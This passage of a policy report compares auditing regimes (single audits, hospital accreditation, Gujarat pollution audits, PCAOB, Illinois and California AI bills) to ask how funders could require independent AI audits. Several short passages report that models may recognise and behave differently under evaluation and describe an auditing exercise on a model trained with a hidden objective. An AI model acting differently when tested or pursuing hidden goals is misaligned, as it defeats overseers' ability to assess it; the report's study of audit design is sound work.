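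The federal grant recipient hires its own auditor, as the auditee does under the Illinois AI law. The auditor examines the recipient's accounts and tests whether the recipient obeyed the rules of its main federal programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse*, a single audit covers the processes and policies used to manage all of a recipient's grants, but does not examine each award in detail.

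The best study of these audits, the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007), is nearly 20 years old. Federal inspectors general and three state auditors reviewed a random sample of 208 audits submitted in 2003–04, reading each auditor's working papers and giving the auditor a chance to respond. They rated an audit "acceptable" if its faults did not cast doubt on the auditor's conclusions, of "limited reliability" if the faults cast doubt on some of those conclusions, and "unacceptable" if nobody could rely on the opinion on at least one major programme or if the report contained a serious error.

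| Federal money the recipient spent in the year | Audits reviewed | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 96 of 852 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to $50 million | 112 of 37,671 | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All, weighted by number of audits | 208 of 38,523 | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

About a third of the audits were worthless for their main purpose. The margins of error are roughly five to eight percentage points. In 16 of the 208 audits, the auditor reported examining a major programme that nobody had examined. The reviewers attributed most of the faults at least partly to a lack of professional care.

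The accounting profession preferred to cite the share of federal money covered by acceptable audits, which was 92.9% in the sample. Costello (2007), testifying for the state boards that license accountants, called this "substantial success" in *David Costello Statement, 10/25/07*. The figure overstates how well the auditors did because the reviewers deliberately included many of the biggest recipients, which accounted for more than 99% of the money in the sample. Among all recipients, the biggest spent only about five times as much as the rest combined. Acceptable audits covered 93.2% of the money in the sample that went to the biggest recipients and 56.3% of the money that went to the rest. Weighting the two groups by their actual spending gives (5 × 93.2% + 56.3%) ÷ 6, or about 87%.

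Even 87% would reassure a treasury official, who cares most about where the money is. It would reassure an AI funder less, because smaller recipients had the worse audits and a small laboratory with a modest grant can build a dangerous system.

The study may also make the audits look worse than they were, because the reviewers graded them on their working papers, and some auditors insisted that they had done tests they had not written down. The reviewers did not go back to the recipients to look for misspent money, so the study does not show whether poorly documented audits reached the right conclusion or well-documented ones missed fraud.

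Nobody has repeated the national study. The closest equivalents are reviews by individual inspectors general. For example, the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed 58 audits of education funding in 2024, including 35 single audits. Here too, closer reviews found deficiencies more often. Staff read only the report and related filings for 41 of the audits and found deficiencies in 28. For the other 17, they also read the working papers and found deficiencies in all of them.

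The office used its judgement to choose the 58 audits from more than 18,000 submitted, so its finding that 78% had deficiencies can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest. Many of the faults were minor. In the 2007 study, about 80% of audits had more than one or two trivial faults, so there is no sign of improvement since then. The Education Department rejected, or planned to reject, the three worst audits and require new ones. The office referred the accountants responsible to their licensing boards, but by March 2025 it had not heard whether anyone had disciplined them.

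### Missing audits and ignored findings

US agencies often cannot tell when a required report is missing, although the incentive model assumed that a funder always notices. A recipient must file a single audit when its total spending from all federal sources passes the threshold, and no single agency sees that total. GAO's *Single Audits* (2024) found that the government's central database of audits had no way to identify recipients that should have filed one but did not.

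Agencies that tried to check could make basic mistakes. GAO's *Single Audits* (2017) describes the health department's search for recipients that owed an audit for 2013. The search left out everyone funded by the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the department's largest source of grants to states, because it used the agency's former name.

An audit also achieves little if the funder ignores it. Agencies have six months after receiving a report to tell the recipient in writing what it must do about each finding. When GAO checked 16 findings at the Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service, the service had sent decisions on three, all of them late. The sample was small and not meant to represent the whole service. Officials explained that they found the audits inconsistent in quality and too general to be of much use, and preferred their own reviews, so poor audits and inattentive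 funders can reinforce each other.

Some problems have stayed open for years after an auditor found them, which is a failure of follow-up rather than of the audit. Recipients spent $6.97 trillion directly from 2017 to 2021, and GAO linked $1.17 trillion of it to severe findings that were repeated over several years. Recipients did not necessarily misspend that money, because a severe finding can concern weak controls that nobody exploited. GAO also identified 213 findings from 2015 or earlier that recipients had still not resolved in 2021.

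Congress responded with the *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act* (2024). Agencies must now identify recipients that owed an audit and did not have one, and the first list is due by 23 December 2026. The act also requires a new government-wide study of audit quality by December 2027 and another every six years, but it provides no extra money. By mid-February 2026, the White House budget office had given GAO no sign that it had chosen an agency to lead the study.

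### Hospital accreditation

A hospital must meet Medicare's health and safety conditions before the programme will pay it. Since 1965 it has been able to satisfy most of them by getting accredited by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, instead of being inspected by a state agency. The hospital pays the accreditor, and experiments suggest that who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports.

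Medicare checks this system by having state inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals, usually within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and look for the same kinds of serious deficiency. In 2004 GAO analysed these paired inspections from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 for 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, including 123 where the Joint Commission had found none.

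Those counts give very different failure rates for the accreditor, depending on the denominator. Medicare uses a "disparity rate", the share of all sampled hospitals where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency that the state found. Here that was 123 out of 500, or 25%. But the accreditor missed the problem at 123 of the 157 hospitals known to have one, or 78%. The disparity rate also depends on how many hospitals have serious deficiencies. If only one in ten did, an accreditor that never found anything would have a disparity rate of just 10%.

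The Joint Commission also found serious deficiencies at some hospitals where state inspectors had found none, so part of the gap arises because both reviewers are fallible and notice different things. Other deficiencies may have appeared between the two visits, although Medicare officials try to count only those that probably existed when the accreditor visited.

Medicare could do little with the result because Congress had written the Joint Commission's role in hospital accreditation into the Medicare statute, so officials could not withdraw its authority however badly it performed. Congress removed that protection in 2008, but the disparity rate did not fall afterwards. Across all hospital accreditors, it was just under 40% in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, in samples of roughly 100 hospitals a year. In 2018 Medicare began to test a different method, in which state inspectors watch the accreditor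 at work. This removes the delay between the accreditor's inspection and the state's, but an accreditor may well be more careful when a government inspector is watching.

Of the three regimes, only the one for hospitals has good data on harm, because researchers can count deaths. Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 hospitals in the *BMJ* in 2018, using more than four million Medicare admissions. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that relied on state inspections. For common operations, the rate was 2.4% at both. These figures show that private accreditation is about as good as state inspection, but not whether either reduces deaths compared with no review, because every hospital in the study had some form of outside review.

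Barnett, Olenski and Jena found in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017 that 7.0% of patients who entered hospital during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission inspection died, compared with 7.2% of those who entered in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care while inspectors are present and then return to their usual habits. An inspection can therefore prevent some harm and still give inspectors too favourable a picture of the hospital.

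College accreditors control money even more directly, because students cannot get federal grants or loans to attend a college unless an accreditor recognised by the Education Department has approved it. One accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), kept approving campuses of two for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, while state and federal authorities investigated the companies. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT in 2016. The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016, but a court ordered it to reconsider, and the next education secretary restored it in 2018. In 2020 reporters from *USA Today* visited a college in South Dakota that ACICS had accredited and found no sign of students or teachers. The department withdrew recognition for good in August 2022. ACICS could cut off a college's main source of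 income, but doing so would have stranded students and lost ACICS a paying member.

### Where AI audits differ

In an AI audit, as in these reviews, the auditee would often choose and pay the reviewer, the funder would see mainly paperwork, and few people would check the reviewer's work. But reviewers in the older regimes had many written requirements to apply. The inspectors general could reject a third of single audits because accountants already had rules about what working papers must contain, while no such rules exist yet for judging whether a model is dangerous.

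Ethics boards have run into this problem. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 US sites assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within accepted medical guidelines. More babies died in the lower group, while more in the higher group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness. Federal officials concluded in 2013 that the board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks. They then paused enforcement while they worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable". GAO reports that they were still finalising the guidance in January 2023, almost 50 years after Congress required the boards.

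AI systems also change faster than the organisations in these older regimes. A hospital has much the same building and staff two months after an inspection, whereas a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or rewrite its instructions within days. A funder can require the auditor to name the version examined and ask for a new audit after any substantial change, but it would have to define "substantial" in advance. This is less of a problem for compliance audits, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models.

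An AI model is easier to re-check than a hospital in one respect, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the audited model and a second auditor can run the same tests on it a year later. Any difference in the results would then come from the auditors, their methods or chance, not from changes in the model. This would make a back-check more informative than Medicare's, as long as the funder's terms require the developer to keep the copy and let the second auditor use it. Both auditors could still be wrong in the same way, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, as hospital staff seem to do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use.

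Harm is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers can compare hospitals by counting deaths among millions of patients, but nobody can rank AI auditors by the catastrophes they have prevented. An alternative, modeled on GAO's fake device, is to give auditors a case with a known fault and see who finds it. GAO has proposed mock research plans as one way to evaluate ethics boards. In a similar test of AI auditing in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model questions and read its answers, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

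## How can auditors be kept independent of the organisations they audit?

Hospitals and federal grant recipients pay the outsiders who review them. The regulator or funder wants to learn what is wrong, but the auditee wants a clean report and decides whether to hire the auditor again. Even without a bribe, an auditor can give in to this pressure once it notices that strict auditors lose clients.

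Research on this conflict of interest was mostly theoretical until four economists tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors became far more truthful under new rules, which included no longer letting plants choose or pay their auditors.

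### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the regulator an audit every year. Normally, the plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant that filed no audit.

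Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it considered them unreliable. Industry then asked a court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator was not following up.

The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. For each selected plant, the researchers drew an auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered, and paid it a flat $900 from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, then rechecked a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.

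In the second year, the researchers also based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The back-checks found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

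| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, although the particle figures show that some assigned auditors were still skewing their results. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

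About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit.

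The new rules did not increase the share of plants that were audited. About 70% of the plants with assigned auditors filed a report each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. NIH, by contrast, obtained nearly all the missing clinical trial results, but it did not test whether they had been reported honestly.

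### Which parts of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so they tested the changes as one package. They found that the package worked, but could not determine how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks.

Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. Something else might have changed then, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, since audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check on one of their clients.

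The firms that worked under both sets of rules behaved differently at different plants. This helps to rule out two other explanations for the scheme's success: that it merely attracted better auditors, and that the extra income made firms more honest in general.

The researchers argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee for itself or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when some reports are checked. And an auditor chosen at random still cannot do the work if the fee doesn't cover laboratory work. A funder that copied only the cheapest part of the package could not count on getting the same results as in Gujarat. The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, against tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. The experiment lasted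 only two years, and auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them over a longer period.

Factory audits provide less rigorous evidence from a much larger sample. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and when one of the auditors had visited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. Payers and auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run. But the findings suggest that a funder should rotate auditors even if it pays them, and that auditors with no ties to the factory may still miss many violations if they are poorly trained.

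### Financial auditors under close supervision

Listed companies in the US choose and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors are supervised much more closely than auditors in Gujarat were. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a yearly fee. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

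Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The audited company's accounts may still be correct in these cases, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate is not representative of all audits.

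Among all the firms inspected, 46% of audits failed this test in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB. The four largest firms did better. Their failure rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It fell again to 8% in 2025. At EY, inspectors found 18 of 64 audits deficient in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

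Some of this improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that progress accelerated as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. The PCAOB also completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. However, its inspectors were still finding faults. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the two smaller firms in the same group of reports.

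Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better auditing and how much from more lenient inspection. An AI funder would have the same difficulty with its back-checks unless it occasionally gave the checkers a case with a known fault. The high rates of earlier years are also a warning, because they occurred despite yearly inspections and a real risk of fines, neither of which AI auditors have faced so far.

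### Independence rules in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 let organisations choose their own auditors but try to prevent conflicts of interest by prohibiting certain ties. The table compares the engrossed Illinois text from the Illinois General Assembly with the enacted California text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The developer, which must hire an auditor every year | Whoever wants an audit, since the law requires none |
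| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The auditee may pay reasonable compensation |
| Financial and other ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The auditor may have no financial, business, employment or other tie likely to impair its independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | The auditor may not do it |
| Auditing a recent employer | No specific rule | Staff must wait 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
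| Taking a job with the auditee | No specific rule | Staff may not seek or accept one during the audit |

California's rules are broader than those of Illinois, which relies more on disclosure. In Illinois, the audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts they have and how the auditor manages them. Before passing the California bill, legislators removed a ban on auditors taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted version, an auditor can start negotiating a job with the auditee within days of signing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

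Neither statute stops a developer from replacing an auditor that gave it an unfavourable report, so an auditor whose fee is safe this year may still lose next year's contract. Neither limits how long an auditor can keep the same client, although Gujarat's old scheme produced false reports despite a three-year limit. Large AI developers attract more public attention than textile plants, so their auditors have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with few auditors, but doubt it is enough without oversight.

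California relies on reports of misconduct to catch bad auditors. New York City's experience with complaints suggests that few will arrive, especially because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its findings only to the auditee. The auditor's staff would be best placed to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation if they do. It also requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a funder could examine them in a back-check.

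### Access and levels of assurance

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still end up repeating what the developer tells it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At higher levels, it takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation.

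| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater assurance than level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

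Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, governance documents and records of how the company uses its computing power, and to interview staff. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Developers now usually grant such access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

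The authors also call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They say the field should urgently explore alternatives to having audited organisations pay their auditors. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models or promote auditing, so they may benefit from wider use of audits, but most of their independence proposals would restrict auditors more than current law does.

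Close access to a company can make auditors less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. According to Mondaq, an executive order in California directed officials to study a similar arrangement for the state's designated verifiers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development* that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without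 someone to explain them.

An auditor could work in the developer's offices while an outside party keeps the power to choose and remove them. Regular rotation would limit how close auditors become to the developer, although each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where that learning is expensive.

### Grading independence

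*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes replacing the usual yes-or-no test of independence with three grades from 0 to 3. The scheme is designed for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and for audits in which another AI does some of the checking.

One grade depends on who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a separate team under the same management scores 1, and an outside organisation paid by the auditee scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access. An ordinary Illinois audit could score at most 2.

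Another grade of independence concerns the technical substrate, meaning the models, tools and other components that the auditor's AI shares with the system it examines. Two AIs from the same family may have the same blind spots. If each misses a share *p* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 20%, both miss 4% of faults with no correlation and 12% with a correlation of 0.5. With perfect correlation both miss 20%, so the second AI catches nothing the first missed. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent auditors, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had this weakness because it relied on an OpenAI model.

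The evidence grade depends on who could have tampered with the records. An agent's own account of what it did scores 0, and logs controlled by its provider score 1. Records that nobody can secretly alter after the event score 2, and records that nobody could have fabricated, such as those produced inside specially protected hardware, score 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a funder appointed and paid the auditor but let it rely on the developer's ordinary logs, the audit would score 3 for people and only 1 overall. The rule stops a developer from advertising its auditor's independence while controlling all the evidence. But it also hides progress, since replacing an auditor paid by the developer would leave the overall grade in this example at 1. A funder should therefore ask for all three grades, as the authors recommend. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional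 internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find, but that figure depends on correlations and reporting rates they assumed.

Even genuine records can mislead. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found in August 2026 that leading models behave slightly differently depending on the user's apparent identity. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A perfect log of an audit would record that caution without showing how the model responds to ordinary users. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade cannot make up for a badly designed audit, which would produce only "well-attested irrelevance".

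### What a funder could do

A funder can use its grant terms to change who appoints and pays the auditor, without waiting for a new law. It could keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude those with ties to a recipient and draw one of the rest at random. The recipient would have to give that auditor access but could not reject it for being strict. The Illinois text does not appear to prevent a developer from also using this auditor to meet its legal duty, provided the developer formally hires it.

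The funder could pay for the audits by setting aside a small share of every award. Suppose it makes 100 awards of $5 million and 25 of the projects need an audit costing $200,000. The audits would cost $5 million, and repeating 20% of them at the same price would bring the total to $6 million, or 1.2% of all the award money. If only the 25 audited projects paid, the levy would be 4.8%, which might discourage applicants from proposing work that needs an audit. With awards of $1 million, even the shared levy would be 6%, so a funder of small projects would have to limit audits to the riskiest projects.

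Back-checks also help deter sham audits. In the earlier example of a $5 million grant, the funder had to detect more than 18% of shams. Repeating a random 20% of audits would achieve that if back-checks always exposed a sham. If they exposed only four in five, the funder would have to repeat at least 23%. For a $1 million grant the threshold was 90%, so it matters more to assign auditors at random, which stops the recipient from choosing one willing to do a sham audit.

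Gujarat's practice of paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to apply to AI audits. Two engineers measuring pollution from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a company substantially followed its safety plan. If the first auditor loses money whenever the second disagrees, it may write what it expects the second to conclude. The funder could pay for accuracy where a second auditor can repeat a test on a saved copy of the model. For compliance audits, it could have the second auditor re-examine a sample of the same records, and stop giving work to auditors that repeatedly miss serious problems. Paying a bonus for each problem found would encourage auditors to exaggerate.

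Having the funder pay the auditor creates a different conflict. Grant officers want their programme to look successful, and an auditor that depends on them for work may avoid embarrassing them. A separate office with its own budget should choose the auditors and order back-checks of their work. Several funders could share such an office, which would also make each auditor less dependent on any single funder.

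### Too few auditors without ties

Random assignment requires several qualified auditors. According to a California Legislature analysis, business groups including the state's Chamber of Commerce called the AB 1405 bill premature, partly because they said qualified auditors did not yet exist. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Most people with that expertise have worked for an AI developer or hope to. If a funder has three suitable auditors and two have recently advised the recipient, only one is left to assign.

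The Gujarat results weaken this objection, because the same firms that wrote false reports for their own clients reported more truthfully under different rules. The researchers did not need auditors with no history in the industry. But they could choose from dozens of certified firms, and the work required standard sampling equipment. A funder that wants tests of a model's dangerous capabilities would have far fewer auditors to choose from.

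Past work for a large AI company also matters less when the auditee is a university group or a young firm, as most grant recipients would be. A former OpenAI engineer has no obvious reason to go easy on a university's medical model. Ties between academics may be a bigger problem, since specialists in a small field often know each other. But science funders already bar reviewers from judging the proposals of recent co-authors and colleagues, and they could apply the same rules to auditors.

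If every available specialist has some tie to the auditee, Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their expertise through subcontracts and consortia. A specialist who once worked for the auditee could explain the technology, while someone without ties chose the tests and signed the conclusions. The funder would also have to pay enough to attract people who could earn more at the developers. In Gujarat, researchers offered auditors nearly twice the usual fee, and more volunteered than the researchers needed.

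## How could grant terms require independent review of AI systems?

A funder that wants to choose and pay auditors itself has to say so in its grant terms, and US federal agencies have put almost nothing about AI in theirs. Bateyko and Levy looked for terms about AI in the notices that agencies publish to invite applications, which explain who may apply, how the agency will judge proposals and what winners may not do with the money. They collected the full text of 40,514 notices posted on Grants.gov between 2009 and 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched for 13 keywords, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices to read by hand. Of these, 407 funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it, and only nine set criteria or conditions specific to AI.

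Most of the nine asked applicants to disclose how they would use AI, or discouraged or banned some uses. The Library of Congress, for example, barred recipients from using generative AI to write teaching materials. A 2018 notice from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, came closest to requiring an independent audit. Developers of tools against human trafficking had to hand over their prototypes so that a third party could audit them, but only at the end of the award, when the agency would have had little money left to withhold.

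The true number of conditions is probably higher, because agencies don't have to upload full notices to Grants.gov and the two biggest funders of basic research, NIH and the National Science Foundation, are missing from the data. Of the 407 notices, 25 concerned uses that can seriously affect people's rights, including a 2016 programme to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend.

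### Why federal AI rules skip grants

White House policy helps explain the gap. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets spending rules for federal agencies, ordered them to manage the risks of the AI they use. Its memorandum, M-24-10, expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked for the same rules to apply to them. The 2025 replacement, M-25-21, does not cover grants either. Under M-25-21, an agency that buys AI for a high-impact use must assess its effects, test it before use, monitor it and consult the public, but a city that buys the same software with that agency's grant has no such duty.

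Agencies could still write their own rules, but few seem interested. Bateyko and Levy checked 22 agencies' plans for carrying out the 2024 memorandum and found two passing mentions of grants. A notice from January 2025, just after their study period, asked researchers evaluating AI in criminal justice to identify risks to safety and rights, but that is self-certification rather than independent review.

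The housing department's security-camera grants show what can happen without a rule. Some officials tracked tenants with facial recognition and searched the recordings for lease violations that would justify evictions, and the department did not intervene when members of Congress asked it to. A grant condition may do little better if nobody checks that recipients comply. Grants for predictive policing already required recipients to obey civil-rights laws. According to the Federation of American Scientists, senators called for a pause in those grants because the Justice Department had not checked whether recipients' use of AI complied.

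### Reviews of research plans at Stanford and in the EU

Research funders often ask applicants about their work's effects on society, but mainly about the benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the usual wording, which refers to public benefit and the needs of society, gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

Stanford University created a more demanding review, a panel called the Ethics and Society Review that examines proposals for AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. University ethics boards usually skip such projects because the boards' role is to protect people who take part in a study, and research on algorithms has no participants. Stanford's panel considers harm to people outside the study.

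Applicants to one of the university's AI institutes had to submit a short statement with their proposal that named the project's main risks to society, listed the principles they would follow to reduce them, and explained how the research design applied those principles. For example, a team building software to keep students enrolled might notice that it could learn to focus on students who were easy to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team could bring in a specialist on inclusive education and test how well the software worked for different groups.

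The institute first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. A panel of professors from fields including medicine, philosophy and computer science then read the researchers' statements and sent back questions or suggestions. The institute released the money only after the panel had finished. The institute kept the final decision, so the panel could recommend rejecting a project but could not block one.

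The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It followed up with the researchers at least once on every large proposal and on 29% of the smaller seed grants. In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

This evidence is encouraging about the burden of review but less informative about its benefit. Researchers judged for themselves whether the panel had influenced them, and nobody compared their finished systems with those of a similar group that had skipped the review. The panel's members also worked for the same university as the researchers they were reviewing. Like an ethics board, the panel read plans before the work began, so it could not catch faults that appeared once the software existed.

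Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, uses outside experts to review the ethics of proposals. Applicants first complete an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI. The European Commission, or the body that runs the grant competition, then screens proposals with the experts' help and sends those with serious or complex problems for a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, refuse it or attach requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, and these requirements become part of the grant agreement. The funder can also order ethics checks during the project. Under the programme's 2021 regulation, the funder must reject or end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable.

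An ethics check is broader than an AI audit and usually shallower. The reviewers ask whether the project has its approvals, protects personal data and respects the people it studies, but they do not normally run the model. The public may also learn little about what the reviewers found. An earlier EU programme spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, which tested software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, sued for the project's documents, including its ethics reports. In 2021 the EU's General Court gave him only partial access, to protect the companies' commercial interests, and he lost his appeal in 2023.

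### The US order on biological research

A much harsher funding condition now applies to US research on dangerous microbes. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order of 5 May, targets experiments that make a microbe more harmful, such as by helping it spread or resist drugs. Every federal life-science grant must include a term making compliance material to the government's decision to pay, which matters if someone later sues over a false certification of compliance. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The funding agency may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole institution.

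The United States Government (2026) set out the review system in a policy dated 20 July 2026. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposed experiment is dangerous or might be, and an official at their institution certifies the application. If there is a potential danger, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps write a risk assessment. The assessment goes to a single national review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. Federal funding agencies set up this body, so the body is independent of the researchers but not of the funders.

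The policy also addresses unchecked claims of exemption, which made New York City's audit law ineffective. The national body receives statements from researchers who say their work poses no such danger, and may check up to 25% of these statements at random each year. If it checked the full 25%, a laboratory that made a false denial in four separate years would have a 68% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). With five years of funding at stake, that is a serious deterrent. But the body may check far fewer statements, and it could misjudge those it does check.

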